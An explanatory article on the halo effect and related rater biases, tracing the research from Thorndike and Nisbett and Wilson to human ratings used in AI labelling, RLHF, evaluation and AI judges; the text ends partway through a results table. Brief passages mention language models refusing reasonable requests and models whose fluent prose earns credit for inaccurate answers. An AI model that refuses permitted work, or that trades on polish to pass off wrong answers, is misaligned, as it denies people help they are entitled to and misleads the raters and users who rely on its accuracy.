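# The halo effect and other cognitive biases in human judgements of AI outputs and in labelled datasets

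## The halo effect and how human judgements become data

The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression, or of one salient quality, on judgements of other qualities. It is a cognitive bias, a regular way in which human judgement departs from what the evidence supports. Early studies examined ratings of officers, cadets and teachers. The effect matters to artificial intelligence because many AI systems learn from human ratings and labels, and people also use such ratings to help judge which systems are good.

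Suppose a company pays someone to score answers from a language model, a program that generates text. One question asks for the years of Marie Curie's two Nobel Prizes. The answer is two well-written paragraphs with accurate background on polonium and radium, but it swaps the years, giving 1903 for chemistry and 1911 for physics. The scorer is asked to rate fluency and accuracy separately, each out of five, and gives five for both.

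The second five might come from ignorance, in which case it isn't a halo effect. It is a halo effect if the same person would have hesitated, or looked up the dates, had the same mistake appeared in a clumsy paragraph. A researcher can test for this by keeping the error, changing the prose, and checking whether the accuracy mark changes. The mark can also fall, as when a correct answer in broken English loses marks for accuracy. The scorer in this example is a rater, meaning anyone who labels, scores or compares items, whether a crowdworker, trained annotator, expert or user. Fluency and accuracy are dimensions, meaning qualities that a rater marks separately.

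### Thorndike's officers

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect. Thorndike (1920) studied ratings from the US Army's Scott rating plan, under which officers gave separate marks for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership, personal qualities and general value to the service. Raters had written guidance on what each heading covered. Personal qualities, for instance, included industry, dependability, loyalty and freedom from conceit, while general value included professional knowledge and the ability to get results.

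Thorndike then measured how strongly the marks for different traits were related, using the correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two sets of marks have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. According to an early handbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, one rater's marks for the intelligence of 137 aviation cadets correlated .51 with those for physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. For the next three raters, physique correlated on average .31 with intelligence, .39 with leadership and .28 with character.

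Thorndike complained that the correlations were "too high and too even". They were too high because a rater should be able to infer little about a man's intellect or loyalty from his build. They were too even because real qualities are related to different degrees, so the correlations between separately judged marks should vary. A general feeling about the man that influenced every mark would make them similar. Thorndike found the same thing when he compared the total Scott rating with ratings of technical ability as a flyer. He regarded flying as a rather specialised skill, yet the handbook gives an average correlation of .67 between ability as an officer and ability as a flyer. At that level, either rating would account for about 45% of the variation in the other (.67 squared).

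Saal (1980), reviewing the history of research on rating errors, describes Thorndike's halo as a rater's tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior. That is a reasonable reading of the figures but not the only possible one, because Thorndike couldn't hold the cadets' real qualities fixed while the rater's impression changed. Some of the correlation may have been true halo, which arises because the qualities really go together, and only the rest illusory halo, which the rater's impression adds.

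### The warm instructor and the cold one

More than fifty years later, two psychologists at the University of Michigan still thought the correlational studies had not even established that the effect existed. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) pointed out that people with pleasant personalities may be better looking on average. They also explained how differences in raters' tastes could produce the same correlation. A football player may like hearty people and find brawn attractive, while a drama student may like witty people and find a lean, ascetic face attractive. If heartiness tends to occur with brawn, and wit with a lean face, in the people they rate, each student's marks for likeability and looks will match even though neither judgement influenced the other.

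They also distinguished a weak form of the effect from a strong one. In the weak form, a rater uses a general impression to fill in what they don't know, such as guessing someone's personality from only a photograph. In the strong form, the impression changes the rater's judgement of something they can observe directly. Earlier experiments about real people had mostly shown the weak form, since participants had little other information to use.

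To test the strong form, Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews, each about seven minutes long, with the same Belgian college instructor, who spoke English with a marked French accent. In one he was friendly, flexible and respectful of his students. In the other he was rigid and distrustful, and said he set weekly multiple-choice quizzes because students wouldn't otherwise do the reading. The participants were 118 psychology students who believed the study was about whether brief impressions of teachers match those formed over a whole semester. Half saw the warm interview and half saw the cold one. They then rated, on eight-point scales, how much they would like the teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

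Liking averaged 5.48 in the warm group and 3.18 in the cold group, so the manipulation worked. Ratings of the teacher's attributes followed the same pattern. A substantial majority of the warm group found his physical appearance appealing, while a substantial majority of the cold group found the same appearance irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms split similarly. The warm group divided about evenly on his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating. Nisbett and Wilson report t values (the gap between two group means divided by its standard error) of 4.71, 4.06 and 3.78 for these differences. If the two groups were of equal size, the gaps were roughly 0.87, 0.75 and 0.70 standard deviations, which are large for a psychology experiment.

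The man may really have looked better when he was being pleasant, perhaps because he smiled more, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students. These students' ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions (t below 1 for both). A sample this small can't rule out a small real difference, but the observed differences were under about 0.35 standard deviations, well short of those in the main experiment. The silent films couldn't test his accent, and Nisbett and Wilson thought it conceivable that he spoke less harshly in his warm role, so the results for appearance and mannerisms are safer than the result for accent. They also come from one man playing two parts, which is a weak basis for estimating the general size of the effect.

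Nisbett and Wilson also asked 34 of the original participants whether their liking for the teacher had influenced their ratings of his attributes. Most said that it had no effect, and those who did report an effect were split about equally over its direction. Another 56 were asked the reverse question, whether his attributes had influenced their liking. Those who had seen the cold teacher said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had all made them like him less. They had the direction of influence backwards, although Nisbett and Wilson concede that these students may have been partly right if the man's attributes were unattractive in themselves. In that case, the students who had seen the warm teacher were wrong to report no such influence. When the experimenters pressed the point afterwards, one student said, "I made my judgment about his appearance and then I stuck with it," and most held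 to their denials, some heatedly.

A later experiment, *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, created the impression through description alone. Students who were led to expect a warm lecturer judged him more effective as a teacher, more sociable, more humorous and less irritable than did students who expected a cold one. The results were the same whether they believed he was a professor of physical education or of social psychology. Some of this is closer to the weak form, since "warm" already partly implies "sociable", but it doesn't imply effective teaching in the same way.

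A rater who marks an AI system's answer is somewhere between the two forms. He can see the prose, as the Michigan students could see the instructor's face, but he can't tell from it whether Curie won her physics prize in 1903 or 1911. Unless he checks, he has to assume. His impression of the answer can therefore influence his judgement more than the students' impression of the instructor could influence theirs. Even a sincere assurance that he judged accuracy on its own is weak evidence that he did.

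### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it leaves

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to use more of them, but this reduces only random error. We can write a rater's mark as t + b + e, where t is the mark the answer deserves, b is a shift that all raters share, and e is an error that varies by rater and by day. The random error e is as likely to be positive as negative, so averaging over n independent raters shrinks it in proportion to 1/√n. The systematic error b is the same for every rater, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

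Suppose the Curie answer deserves 2 out of 5 for accuracy according to an expert reference, the careful judgement of specialists used as an estimate of the right answer. Suppose also that fluency raises every rater's mark by one, and that individual marks scatter with a standard deviation of one. A single rater's mark is then around 3, give or take 1. The average of 25 raters is 3, give or take 0.2, and the average of 100 is 3, give or take 0.1. The typical distance from the right mark (the root mean square error) drops from 1.41 with one rater to 1.02 with 25, but no number of raters brings it below 1, because averaging reduces the scatter but not the bias that all the raters share.

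A systematic error can raise some scores and lower others. If fluent answers gain a mark for accuracy and clumsy ones lose a mark, the average over a balanced dataset will be correct, and comparing it with the experts' average would not reveal the error. The answers would still be ranked wrongly. Severity, a rater's general tendency to score lower than others do, averages out when many raters share the work evenly. But if one severe rater marks all the answers from one system, it becomes a systematic error against that system.

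The psychologist Frederic Wells drew the distinction before Thorndike did. *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit* used 20 sets of rankings, mostly by graduate students of English, who ranked ten American authors on general merit and then on ten separate qualities such as charm, clearness and originality. Wells treated close agreement between judges as a sign of accuracy only "in the absence of constant error", and he expected even the best-informed judges to share some constant deviations of period and region. For example, the places judges gave the poet Bryant fell into two clusters. One suggestion was that the higher places came from New Englanders, but Wells had no practical way to check this. He also passed on the suggestion that the reliability of such rankings grows much more slowly than the square root of the number of judges, which is how averages behave when judges share part of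 their error.

Wells's judges agreed more closely about general merit than about the separate qualities. "We are more accurate in our opinions than in our reasons for them," he wrote. He had no outside standard, so "accurate" could only mean that the judges agreed. We would expect this pattern if people form an overall opinion first and partly base their judgements of the separate qualities on it. We would also expect it if qualities such as charm and clearness were just harder to rank.

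### Four places where human judgement enters AI

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* that language models are likely to pick up human biases, because the models learn from data that people created and developers then tune them with instructions and feedback from people. Which biases the models can pick up depends on what the rater sees and what remains in the record.

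The oldest case is the labelling of training data. The rater sees one item, such as a photograph, a comment or a recording, together with instructions and a list of permitted labels or a scale. The record pairs the item with a label such as "contains a bicycle", "abusive" or "trustworthiness 6 out of 7". Where several raters label the same item, the developer often keeps only the majority label or the mean, which removes the disagreement from the data. A model then learns to predict the label from the item. A rater's general impression can affect a trustworthiness rating much more than a bicycle label, because nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person is trustworthy.

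To produce a preference label, a rater reads a request and two answers, usually side by side, and chooses the better one. The label records the choice and sometimes how clear it was. Because the choice combines all the dimensions into one judgement, the label doesn't show whether the winner was more accurate or only better written. Developers can ask raters to explain their choices, but the Michigan students' reports suggest that such explanations may be unreliable. A developer uses many of these labels to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the developer then trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

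Evaluation uses human judgement to measure a finished model. The rater typically sees a request, one answer and a rubric, which is a written guide to what each dimension means and what earns each mark. Some evaluations add a reference answer for comparison. The evaluator records one number per dimension and averages these over many answers into a score for the model. A rubric makes the task clearer, but it doesn't guarantee separate judgements. The Scott plan was in effect a rubric, and Thorndike found his even correlations in marks that officers gave under it. Because human raters are slow and expensive, developers often use an AI judge instead, which is a language model that scores or compares outputs. They commonly check the judge by its agreement with human raters, whose errors then become part of the standard.

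Users supply the last kind of judgement, mostly without thinking of themselves as raters. In a chat product, a user can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answer to their question, and the company records the click with the conversation. On a public comparison site, a user sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site turns the accumulated votes into a ranking, or leaderboard. Users normally get no rubric or training, and a single click covers every dimension of quality at once. They know better than any hired rater whether an answer met their need, but many of them asked because they didn't know the answer, so accuracy is the quality they are least equipped to judge.

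## How halo is measured, and why it is hard to separate from real correlation

Thorndike couldn't observe his cadets' true abilities, so he had to guess how strongly those abilities correlated before he could call the correlations between their ratings too high. He stated his guess for officer ability and flying ability, which he thought could hardly correlate above .40 among cadets. He thought a rater's imperfect knowledge of both would lower this to .25 at most. The correlations from his eight raters ranged from .47 to .91 and averaged .67. His case for halo is the gap between .67 and .25, so it depends on the .25 being right. Someone who believed that capable officers usually make capable pilots would expect a higher correlation and find much less halo in the same ratings.

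### True and illusory halo

W. H. Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, is the usual reference for the term "illusory halo". Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, wrote that an observed correlation combines true and illusory halo unless the qualities are truly unrelated, which they thought rare. Language model answers are unlikely to be an exception. A more capable model probably writes better and knows more, so fluency and accuracy should correlate in a dataset that mixes strong and weak models. The two qualities may hardly correlate among one model's answers to hard questions. A researcher therefore can't use a figure for true halo from one dataset in another.

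Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, describe three possible causes of the illusory part that earlier researchers distinguished. A rater may form a general impression that influences every mark. One striking feature, such as legible handwriting, may dominate his view of the rest. Or he may not grasp how the criteria differ, perhaps because he is tired or doesn't know the guidelines well. A rater who can't tell "relevance" from "helpfulness" will give them similar marks even if no impression influences him. The correlations would look the same as those from a halo effect, although this confusion isn't strictly one and clearer instructions might fix it.

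### Three indices of halo

The oldest index of halo, which Thorndike used, is the average correlation between dimensions. Another common index is the spread (standard deviation) of one rater's marks for one item across dimensions. If a rater gives the Curie answer 5 for fluency, 5 for accuracy and 4 for relevance, the spread is about 0.5. Marks of 5, 2 and 4 have a spread of about 1.2. Researchers take a high correlation or a small spread as a sign of halo. But the spread is also small when an answer is equally good in every respect, or when a lenient rater gives top marks to everything.

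Severity can distort the correlations too. If we pool marks from many raters, the severe ones give low marks on every dimension and the lenient ones give high marks on every dimension, so the dimensions will correlate even if no rater has any halo. A third index deals with this by first fitting a many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), it is one of the most widely used statistical models for assessments that depend on raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to summaries that people and language models scored on several dimensions, in this form:

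log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

P(c) is the probability that a rater gives mark c, and P(c + 1) is the probability that he gives the next mark up. The quality of the summary is θ, the severity of the rater is ρ, and δ is the difficulty of getting high marks on that dimension. Each step on the scale has its own threshold τ, which is the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. The units are logits, meaning logarithms of odds. For a summary with θ = 1, a rater with ρ = 0.5, a dimension with δ = 0.2 and a threshold of −0.3, the log odds are 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the rater gives one of these two marks, he therefore gives the higher one about 65% of the time. A rater one logit more severe would do so about 40% of the time.

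Differences in severity of that size are ordinary. In a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes fitted the model to ratings of essays by 307 people taking a German language test. Although the 18 raters were trained specialists, their severities spanned 4.64 logits, compared with 14.93 for the test-takers' proficiency.

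The residual is the mark a rater gave minus the mark the fitted model predicts. If a rater likes an essay more than his colleagues do and marks it up on every dimension, his residuals for that essay will all be positive, and over many essays his residuals on different dimensions will correlate. Researchers use the average of these correlations as the index of halo, as Sunkavalli (2026) did for essay scores in *LLM Judges as Raters*.

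The basic model's weakness is that it gives each item only one quality, θ, and estimates it from the raters' own marks. If every rater overrates a fluent answer, the model estimates a higher θ for that answer, and the halo does not appear in the residuals. Eckes wrote in the Council of Europe chapter that the model lets researchers examine halo only indirectly.

Rasch software also reports fit statistics, which compare how much a rater's marks deviate from the model's predictions with how much deviation the model predicts. Eckes and Jin explain why these statistics, too, rarely separate halo from real correlation. A rater who gives similar marks on every criterion looks too predictable when the criteria are about equally difficult, but erratic when some are much harder than others, because the model then predicts different marks for them.

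### A worked example

Suppose that the answers in a dataset have two true qualities, accuracy (A) and fluency (F). Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.2. All the raters have the same halo, so that each rating is half the true quality and half the average of the two:

accuracy rating = 0.5A + 0.5 × (A + F)/2 = 0.75A + 0.25F

fluency rating = 0.5F + 0.5 × (A + F)/2 = 0.25A + 0.75F

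The variance of each rating is 0.75² + 0.25² + 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.70. The covariance between the two ratings is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 + (0.75² + 0.25²) × 0.2 = 0.50. The ratings correlate at 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71, although the qualities correlate at only 0.2. An answer at +2 on fluency and −1 on accuracy gets an accuracy rating of 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.25, so raters place it just below average when its accuracy is well below average.

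Real ratings also contain noise. If we add independent noise with a variance of 0.7 to every rating, the covariance stays at 0.50 but the variance rises to 1.40, so one rater's marks correlate at about 0.36. Averaging five raters cuts the noise variance to 0.14, and the averages correlate at 0.50/0.84, or about 0.60. With more raters, the correlation approaches 0.71. Averaging reduces the noise that partly hid the halo, but it doesn't remove the halo. A rise in correlation after adding raters therefore isn't evidence that the new raters are worse.

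In a second dataset, accuracy and fluency really do correlate at 0.71 and the raters have no halo. To match the first dataset's numbers exactly, each quality has a variance of 0.70 and their covariance is 0.50. With the same noise, one rater's ratings again correlate at 0.36 and the averages of five raters at 0.60. If the qualities and the noise follow normal distributions, the two sets of ratings have the same distribution, so nobody can tell which dataset is which from the ratings alone. Yet an accuracy rating of −0.25 for the fluent answer is wrong by 0.75 in the first dataset and would be correct, apart from noise, in the second.

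The residual index fails in the same way. For simplicity, we subtract each answer's average quality instead of fitting a full Rasch model, and assume a panel large enough to estimate that average precisely. The fluency residual is then a quarter of F − A, plus noise, and the accuracy residual is the same quantity with the opposite sign, plus different noise. These residuals correlate at about −0.13, so a panel with a strong halo produces an index below zero. The second dataset also gives −0.13. The index would turn positive only if raters also had private impressions of each answer that raised or lowered both ratings together. If those impressions had a variance of 0.3, the index would be about 0.18.

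### Designs that can tell them apart

The most direct test, used in the Curie example, is to change one quality and hold the others fixed. Raising fluency by 1 raises the accuracy rating by 0.25 in the first dataset and has no effect in the second. The test assumes that the edit changes only fluency, but smoother prose may also make a claim clearer or drop a qualification, in which case a rater may be right to change the accuracy rating. Nisbett and Wilson similarly worried that their instructor might really have looked better when he was being pleasant, so they showed the films without sound to check. The result also depends on the size of the edit. Comparing polished prose with broken English will show a larger effect than the ordinary differences between two good models would produce.

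Researchers who only have existing ratings can compare them with expert ratings. Eckes and Jin credit this design to Balzer and Sulsky (1992), whose *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* reviewed the competing definitions of halo. If ordinary raters' scores on different dimensions correlate more strongly than the experts' do, the excess is illusory halo. The comparison is only fair if both sets of scores are about equally noisy, since noise lowers correlations. Predicting each ordinary rater's accuracy score from the experts' accuracy and fluency scores together is more informative. The experts' fluency score would get a weight of 0.25 in the first dataset and zero in the second.

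This assumes that the experts are right, and even small errors in their marks can distort the result. Suppose that in the second dataset random error adds a quarter to the variance of the experts' accuracy marks. Their fluency marks then carry some information about real accuracy that their accuracy marks miss. The calculation therefore gives fluency a weight of about 0.24, and raters with no halo would look almost the same as raters with one. Eckes and Jin add that experts are expensive, often unavailable, and may have some halo themselves.

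A third design gives each dimension to different raters, so that nobody who marks fluency also marks accuracy. Eckes and Jin report that Lai, Wolfe and Vickers compared this design with the usual one in 2015 and found evidence of less illusory halo when raters marked only one trait. The design works only if the halo comes from a rater's private impression or from giving several marks to one item. But a rater who marks only accuracy still reads the prose, so its fluency can still affect the mark. In the first dataset, all raters mix the qualities in the same way, so one person's accuracy marks would correlate with another person's fluency marks at 0.36, just as one rater's own marks do. A researcher who compared the two designs would find no difference and might conclude that there was no halo. Marais and Andrich call this shared influence a common rater halo effect.

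### The case for a moratorium

By the early 1990s, many applied studies used halo indices as outcome measures. A rater training course, for instance, might count as a success if the correlations between dimensions fell afterwards. Balzer and Sulsky objected that researchers had no agreed definition of halo. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt proposed a moratorium on using the indices as outcome measures in applied research, though not on studying halo itself. They thought four claims about halo error were each wrong or problematic: that it is common, that it comes from the rater, that it inflates correlations because a general evaluation influences specific judgements, and that it does harm.

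Some of the evidence came from earlier experiments by Murphy and Reynolds (1988), reported in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* People rated sets of videotaped performances that varied widely in the true correlation between the qualities being rated. Only extreme differences in true correlation reliably changed the correlations between the ratings. Raters overestimated the true correlation only when it was small. If observed correlations barely follow the true ones, it is hard to tell how much of a high observed correlation is error.

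Halo also did not look like a stable habit of particular raters. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, measured whether raters who showed more halo on one occasion also showed more on another. The stability coefficient averaged .20 when raters saw the same people behave differently, and .18 when they rated different people. Halo was moderately stable only when raters saw the same people in the same performances. It may therefore be hard to identify "high-halo raters" for corrective training.

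Higher correlations between dimensions do not necessarily mean less accurate ratings. *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations* found that more accurate raters tended to have higher correlations between dimensions. The worked example shows one reason. Averaging five raters' accuracy marks raises their correlation with true accuracy from about 0.68 for a single rater to about 0.87, but averaging also raises the correlation between dimensions from 0.36 to 0.60, so the halo index is worse for the more accurate marks.

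Halo can itself make ratings more accurate. Suppose the noise, again with a variance of 0.7, enters earlier, in the rater's perception of each quality. If accuracy and fluency really correlate at 0.6, a rater who reports only his perception of accuracy gives marks that correlate at 0.77 with true accuracy. If he gives fluency a quarter of the weight and accuracy the rest, this rises to 0.79, because fluency is a useful clue to accuracy. When the real correlation is 0.2, the same mixing lowers it to 0.75. Even when mixing improves the marks slightly on average, it still raises the accuracy marks of fluent answers that are wrong, and those may be the answers that someone evaluating a language model most needs to catch.

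*Difficulties in the Statistical Control of Halo* (Murphy, 1982) criticised a method of correcting for halo that removed from each specific rating whatever an overall evaluation could predict. An accurate answer deserves a better overall evaluation partly because it is accurate, so the method removes some of the real differences in accuracy along with the halo.

### Replies

*An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* gives a different explanation for results like those of Murphy and Reynolds. Several studies had found observed correlations below the true ones, which would imply negative halo. The article reanalysed data from two of them, including Murphy and Reynolds's, and supported the idea that this can happen when real, positive halo is combined with inaccurate rating. In the worked example, if the true correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the raters' halo and noise stay the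 same, one rater's observed correlation rises only from 0.36 to 0.45, which is now below the true one. This evidence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the index than to doubt that halo exists.

Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994), in *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, tried to distinguish three possible causes of halo: a general impression, a single salient dimension and a failure to discriminate between dimensions. They found the general impression the most defensible explanation, but wanted tests with other rating methods, so the result may not apply to every kind of rating.

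Murphy, Jako and Anhalt wrote that it is "impossible to separate true from illusory halo in most field settings". Eckes and Jin think this no longer holds in general, because of a model introduced in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects* (Jin and Chiu, 2022). The model sorts raters into two classes. Normal raters make high scores harder to get on some criteria than on others, while halo raters apply one overall standard, so high scores are equally hard to get on every criterion. The model estimates the probability that each rater belongs to the halo class, and in simulations it put over 99% of raters in the right class.

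Eckes and Jin got weaker results when they applied the model to real data from two sets of German essays. Among 18 raters who used three criteria, it flagged one as a halo rater, but with too much uncertainty to support a conclusion. Among 12 raters who used nine criteria, it clearly flagged three. The model did not fit either set better than the ordinary Rasch model, and it moved the average examinee by only about one place in the ranking. Eckes and Jin note that the samples were small and that many of the criteria were about equally difficult, which makes halo raters harder to recognise.

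That last point limits the reply a good deal, because the model detects halo by a rater's failure to mark the harder criteria lower. Someone can mark accuracy one point below fluency on average and still raise both marks whenever he likes an answer, and the model gives no basis for flagging him. In the worked example, accuracy and fluency have the same average, so there is no difference in difficulty for the model to use. The model may well identify raters who ignore the rubric, but the 1993 objection still applies to a halo that every rater shares.

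### Why agreement between raters doesn't settle it

People who collect ratings report agreement more often than any halo index. Some agreement statistics, such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, measure whether raters give the same mark. Others, such as correlations, measure whether raters put the items in the same order. The two kinds can differ widely. In the German data in the Council of Europe chapter, one pair of raters gave the same level to only 24% of 21 essays, yet their levels correlated at .66. One rater was more lenient and never gave an essay a lower level than the other did.

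Both kinds of statistic compare raters only with one another. Eckes describes an "agreement–accuracy paradox", in which high agreement leads people to assume, wrongly, that the marks are accurate. Shared halo can produce high agreement on inaccurate marks. If two separate panels of five rated the answers in the first dataset, their average accuracy marks would correlate at about 0.83, which most researchers would welcome. Both panels' expected mark for the fluent, inaccurate answer would still be −0.25. In the extreme case, where every rater perceives fluency perfectly and copies that mark into the accuracy column, the raters would agree perfectly on accuracy, but their marks would correlate at 0.2 with true accuracy.

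Pressure on raters to agree can make this worse. Eckes warns that it may make ratings less valid if raters settle for superficial features, which are easier to agree on. A company that drops raters who often disagree with the majority could lose the ones who look up the dates.

The same limit applies when researchers use agreement to decide whether a language model can replace a human rater. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) examined 631 student responses in economics and medicine. When the best combination of model and prompt replaced one human rater, agreement stayed the same or improved on 91 of 103 criteria. This is good evidence that the model marks much as the human raters do. But if the human raters gave well-written responses too much credit for reasoning, a model that made the same mistake would agree with them more than one that judged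 the reasoning correctly.

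## When one quality of an answer changes the rating of another

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, changed an answer's relevance while holding its other qualities fixed. They took an answer that a language model had written for one request and showed it, unedited, to raters under a different request. The answer was now irrelevant, but its statements were just as true and it contradicted itself no more than before. If raters found more factual errors and contradictions in it, its irrelevance had affected ratings that shouldn't depend on relevance.

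### Ten errors and one overall score

These mismatched answers, or distractors, accompanied an experiment on 900 outputs. Four language models wrote most of the outputs: MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct and two sizes of Cohere's commercial model, Command. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. People wrote the remaining outputs as reference answers. Each request was for a news summary, a product description or instructions for doing something. The models date from 2023, so we can infer little about current systems from their error rates.

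One group of crowdworkers answered ten yes-or-no questions about each output. They checked whether it was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, badly formatted, off topic, factually wrong or self-contradictory, and whether it refused a reasonable request, misrepresented the request or went beyond what a chatbot can do. A different group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Each output got four judgements of each kind.

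Hosking and colleagues then measured how well the errors one group found predicted the scores the other group gave. They used Lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Each remaining weight is the expected drop in the overall score when that error is present. Six of the ten error types had a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones. The four types with no weight were also the rarest, so the experiment can't show that people are indifferent to them.

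Factuality probably had a low weight because raters often didn't notice factual errors. Nobody told the overall group to check facts, and even the error group agreed less about factuality (0.64 on Gwet's AC1, an agreement statistic that corrects for chance) than about refusal (0.94). In a follow-up experiment on assertive wording, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3% of a subset they checked themselves. The low weight therefore doesn't mean that people would still like an answer once they knew it was wrong. Rarity doesn't explain the low weight either, because raters marked refusals in only about 2% of outputs and factual errors in about 6%. A Lasso normally shrinks the weights of rare errors more, so the method probably understated how much more weight refusal had than factuality.

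The distractor test checked how raters marked separate errors. Raters placed the distractor below the other answer in its pair more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. They correctly marked distractors as less relevant and less faithful to the request, and didn't penalise them for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also marked distractors as less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression of an answer and then expect a bad answer to contain errors.

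### Halo or misunderstanding

The raters may instead have misunderstood the questions. A rater could read "factually incorrect" as "the wrong answer to this request", and "contradicts itself" as "contradicts the request". They would then mark down a distractor on both criteria even if no general impression influenced them.

The instructions make this confusion less likely. Raters were supposed to judge each criterion separately and look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The instructions even included an example that was almost this case, in which a response with correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality and contradiction but fail on relevance. Still, crowdworkers may skim instructions, and the mistakes did fall on two criteria whose names make this confusion easy. The pattern also fits a halo effect. Anyone can see whether an answer refuses or repeats itself, but checking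 a fact takes work, so an impression can more easily influence the factuality mark.

A third possibility is that some of the raters were right. If "It holds 1.7 litres", written about a kettle, appears under the specification of a desk lamp, it reads as a claim about the lamp, and it is false. Hosking and colleagues wanted raters to judge factuality in absolute terms, but that is hard to do when the request supplies the subject of the sentence. This is less of a problem with instructions, such as those for making sloe gin. A repeat of the test that used only instructions of this kind, and first checked that raters understood the criteria, would be much more convincing. The existing test shows that irrelevance lowered the marks for truth, but not how much of the drop was due to the halo effect.

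Other researchers have expected the same kind of mistake. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the rating guide for HANNA, a 2022 collection of machine-generated stories. The guide tells raters that a story unrelated to its prompt should lose marks only for relevance, and adds, "Do not rate 1 everywhere." Raters also commonly misunderstand the criteria. NVIDIA, for example, had to clarify for the raters of its HelpSteer2 dataset whether a reply's coherence depends on earlier turns in the conversation.

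An appendix to the Hosking paper reports what the researchers call a priming effect. The people who checked for errors also gave an overall score at the end, and their scores correlated more strongly with almost every error type than the scores of a group that had never seen the checklist. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist, though a checklist may well draw attention to the errors on it. The same people supplied both the error marks and the scores in the first group, so anyone who disliked an output could have marked it down on both. Such a halo effect would raise the correlations even if the checklist had no influence.

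The systems' average scores also changed. Falcon led MPT by 3.79 to 3.76 among raters without the checklist, and MPT led Falcon by 3.77 to 3.66 among those with it. The human-written references ranked third without the checklist and last with it. These gaps are small enough that chance could explain them.

More recent evidence is only indirect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains raters' written reasons for preferring one answer to another. Words associated with correctness appeared in 49.4% of them, words associated with coherence in 49.5% and words about length in 31.2%. This count suggests that correctness matters about as much as coherence, an apparent improvement on the 2023 result, but it treats words such as "complete", "informative" and "missing" as signs of correctness. It also relies on raters' own accounts of their reasons, and such accounts were unreliable in Nisbett and Wilson's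 experiment.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific texts by human authors with versions that a language model had tried to improve. Readers moderately preferred the model's versions for clarity and excitement. They also slightly preferred them for authenticity, which the researchers hadn't asked the model to improve. A halo from the clearer prose could explain this. But some readers clearly favoured the human texts on authenticity and trustworthiness. In interviews, five participants said most questions other than the one about clarity were hard to answer because they were so subjective. Readers may simply have had different ideas of what "authentic" meant.

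This effect matters most when ratings replace fact-checking. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 used Likert scales, which record a rater's degree of agreement, to judge factual correctness and completeness. They warn that such ratings could lead researchers to conclude that a model is as factually comprehensive as a doctor when it is only as fluent. Their position paper draws on earlier psychology to explain this risk but does not measure it.

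### Trainee teachers marking pupils' English

*Pursuing fair writing assessment* (Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026), a study of school marking, gives more exact figures for the halo effect between qualities. In the study, 200 trainee primary teachers marked stories that sixth-graders had written in English as a foreign language. Most of the trainees (77%) had never assessed an English text. Each trainee marked four randomly chosen stories on nine qualities. After removing one story with offensive content, the researchers had 772 judgements of each quality, covering 34 stories. The trainees read typed copies so that handwriting couldn't affect the marks, but the copies kept the pupils' errors.

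Two experienced teachers with intensive rater training had already marked the same stories, and their marks served as the expert reference. For each quality, the researchers predicted the trainees' marks from the experts' marks on all nine qualities together. A trainee's mark for punctuation should depend only on the experts' mark for punctuation, so they counted a significant weight on any other quality as a halo effect. The weights are in standard deviations. If two stories differ by one standard deviation in spelling (about one point on the five-point scale) and the experts give them equal marks for everything else, a weight of .27 means that the better-spelt story gets a mark .27 standard deviations higher.

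| Quality the trainees marked | Weight of the same quality | Weight of vocabulary | Weight of spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative effect | .01 | .14 | .14* |
| Level of detail | .21* | .17* | .14* |
| Coherence | .13* | .15* | .12 |
| Cohesion | .28* | .23* | .21* |
| Complexity of grammar | .16 | .32* | .22* |
| Correctness of grammar | .10 | .24* | .27* |
| Vocabulary | .40* | – | .28* |
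| Spelling | .39* | .26* | – |
| Punctuation | .45* | .20* | .13* |

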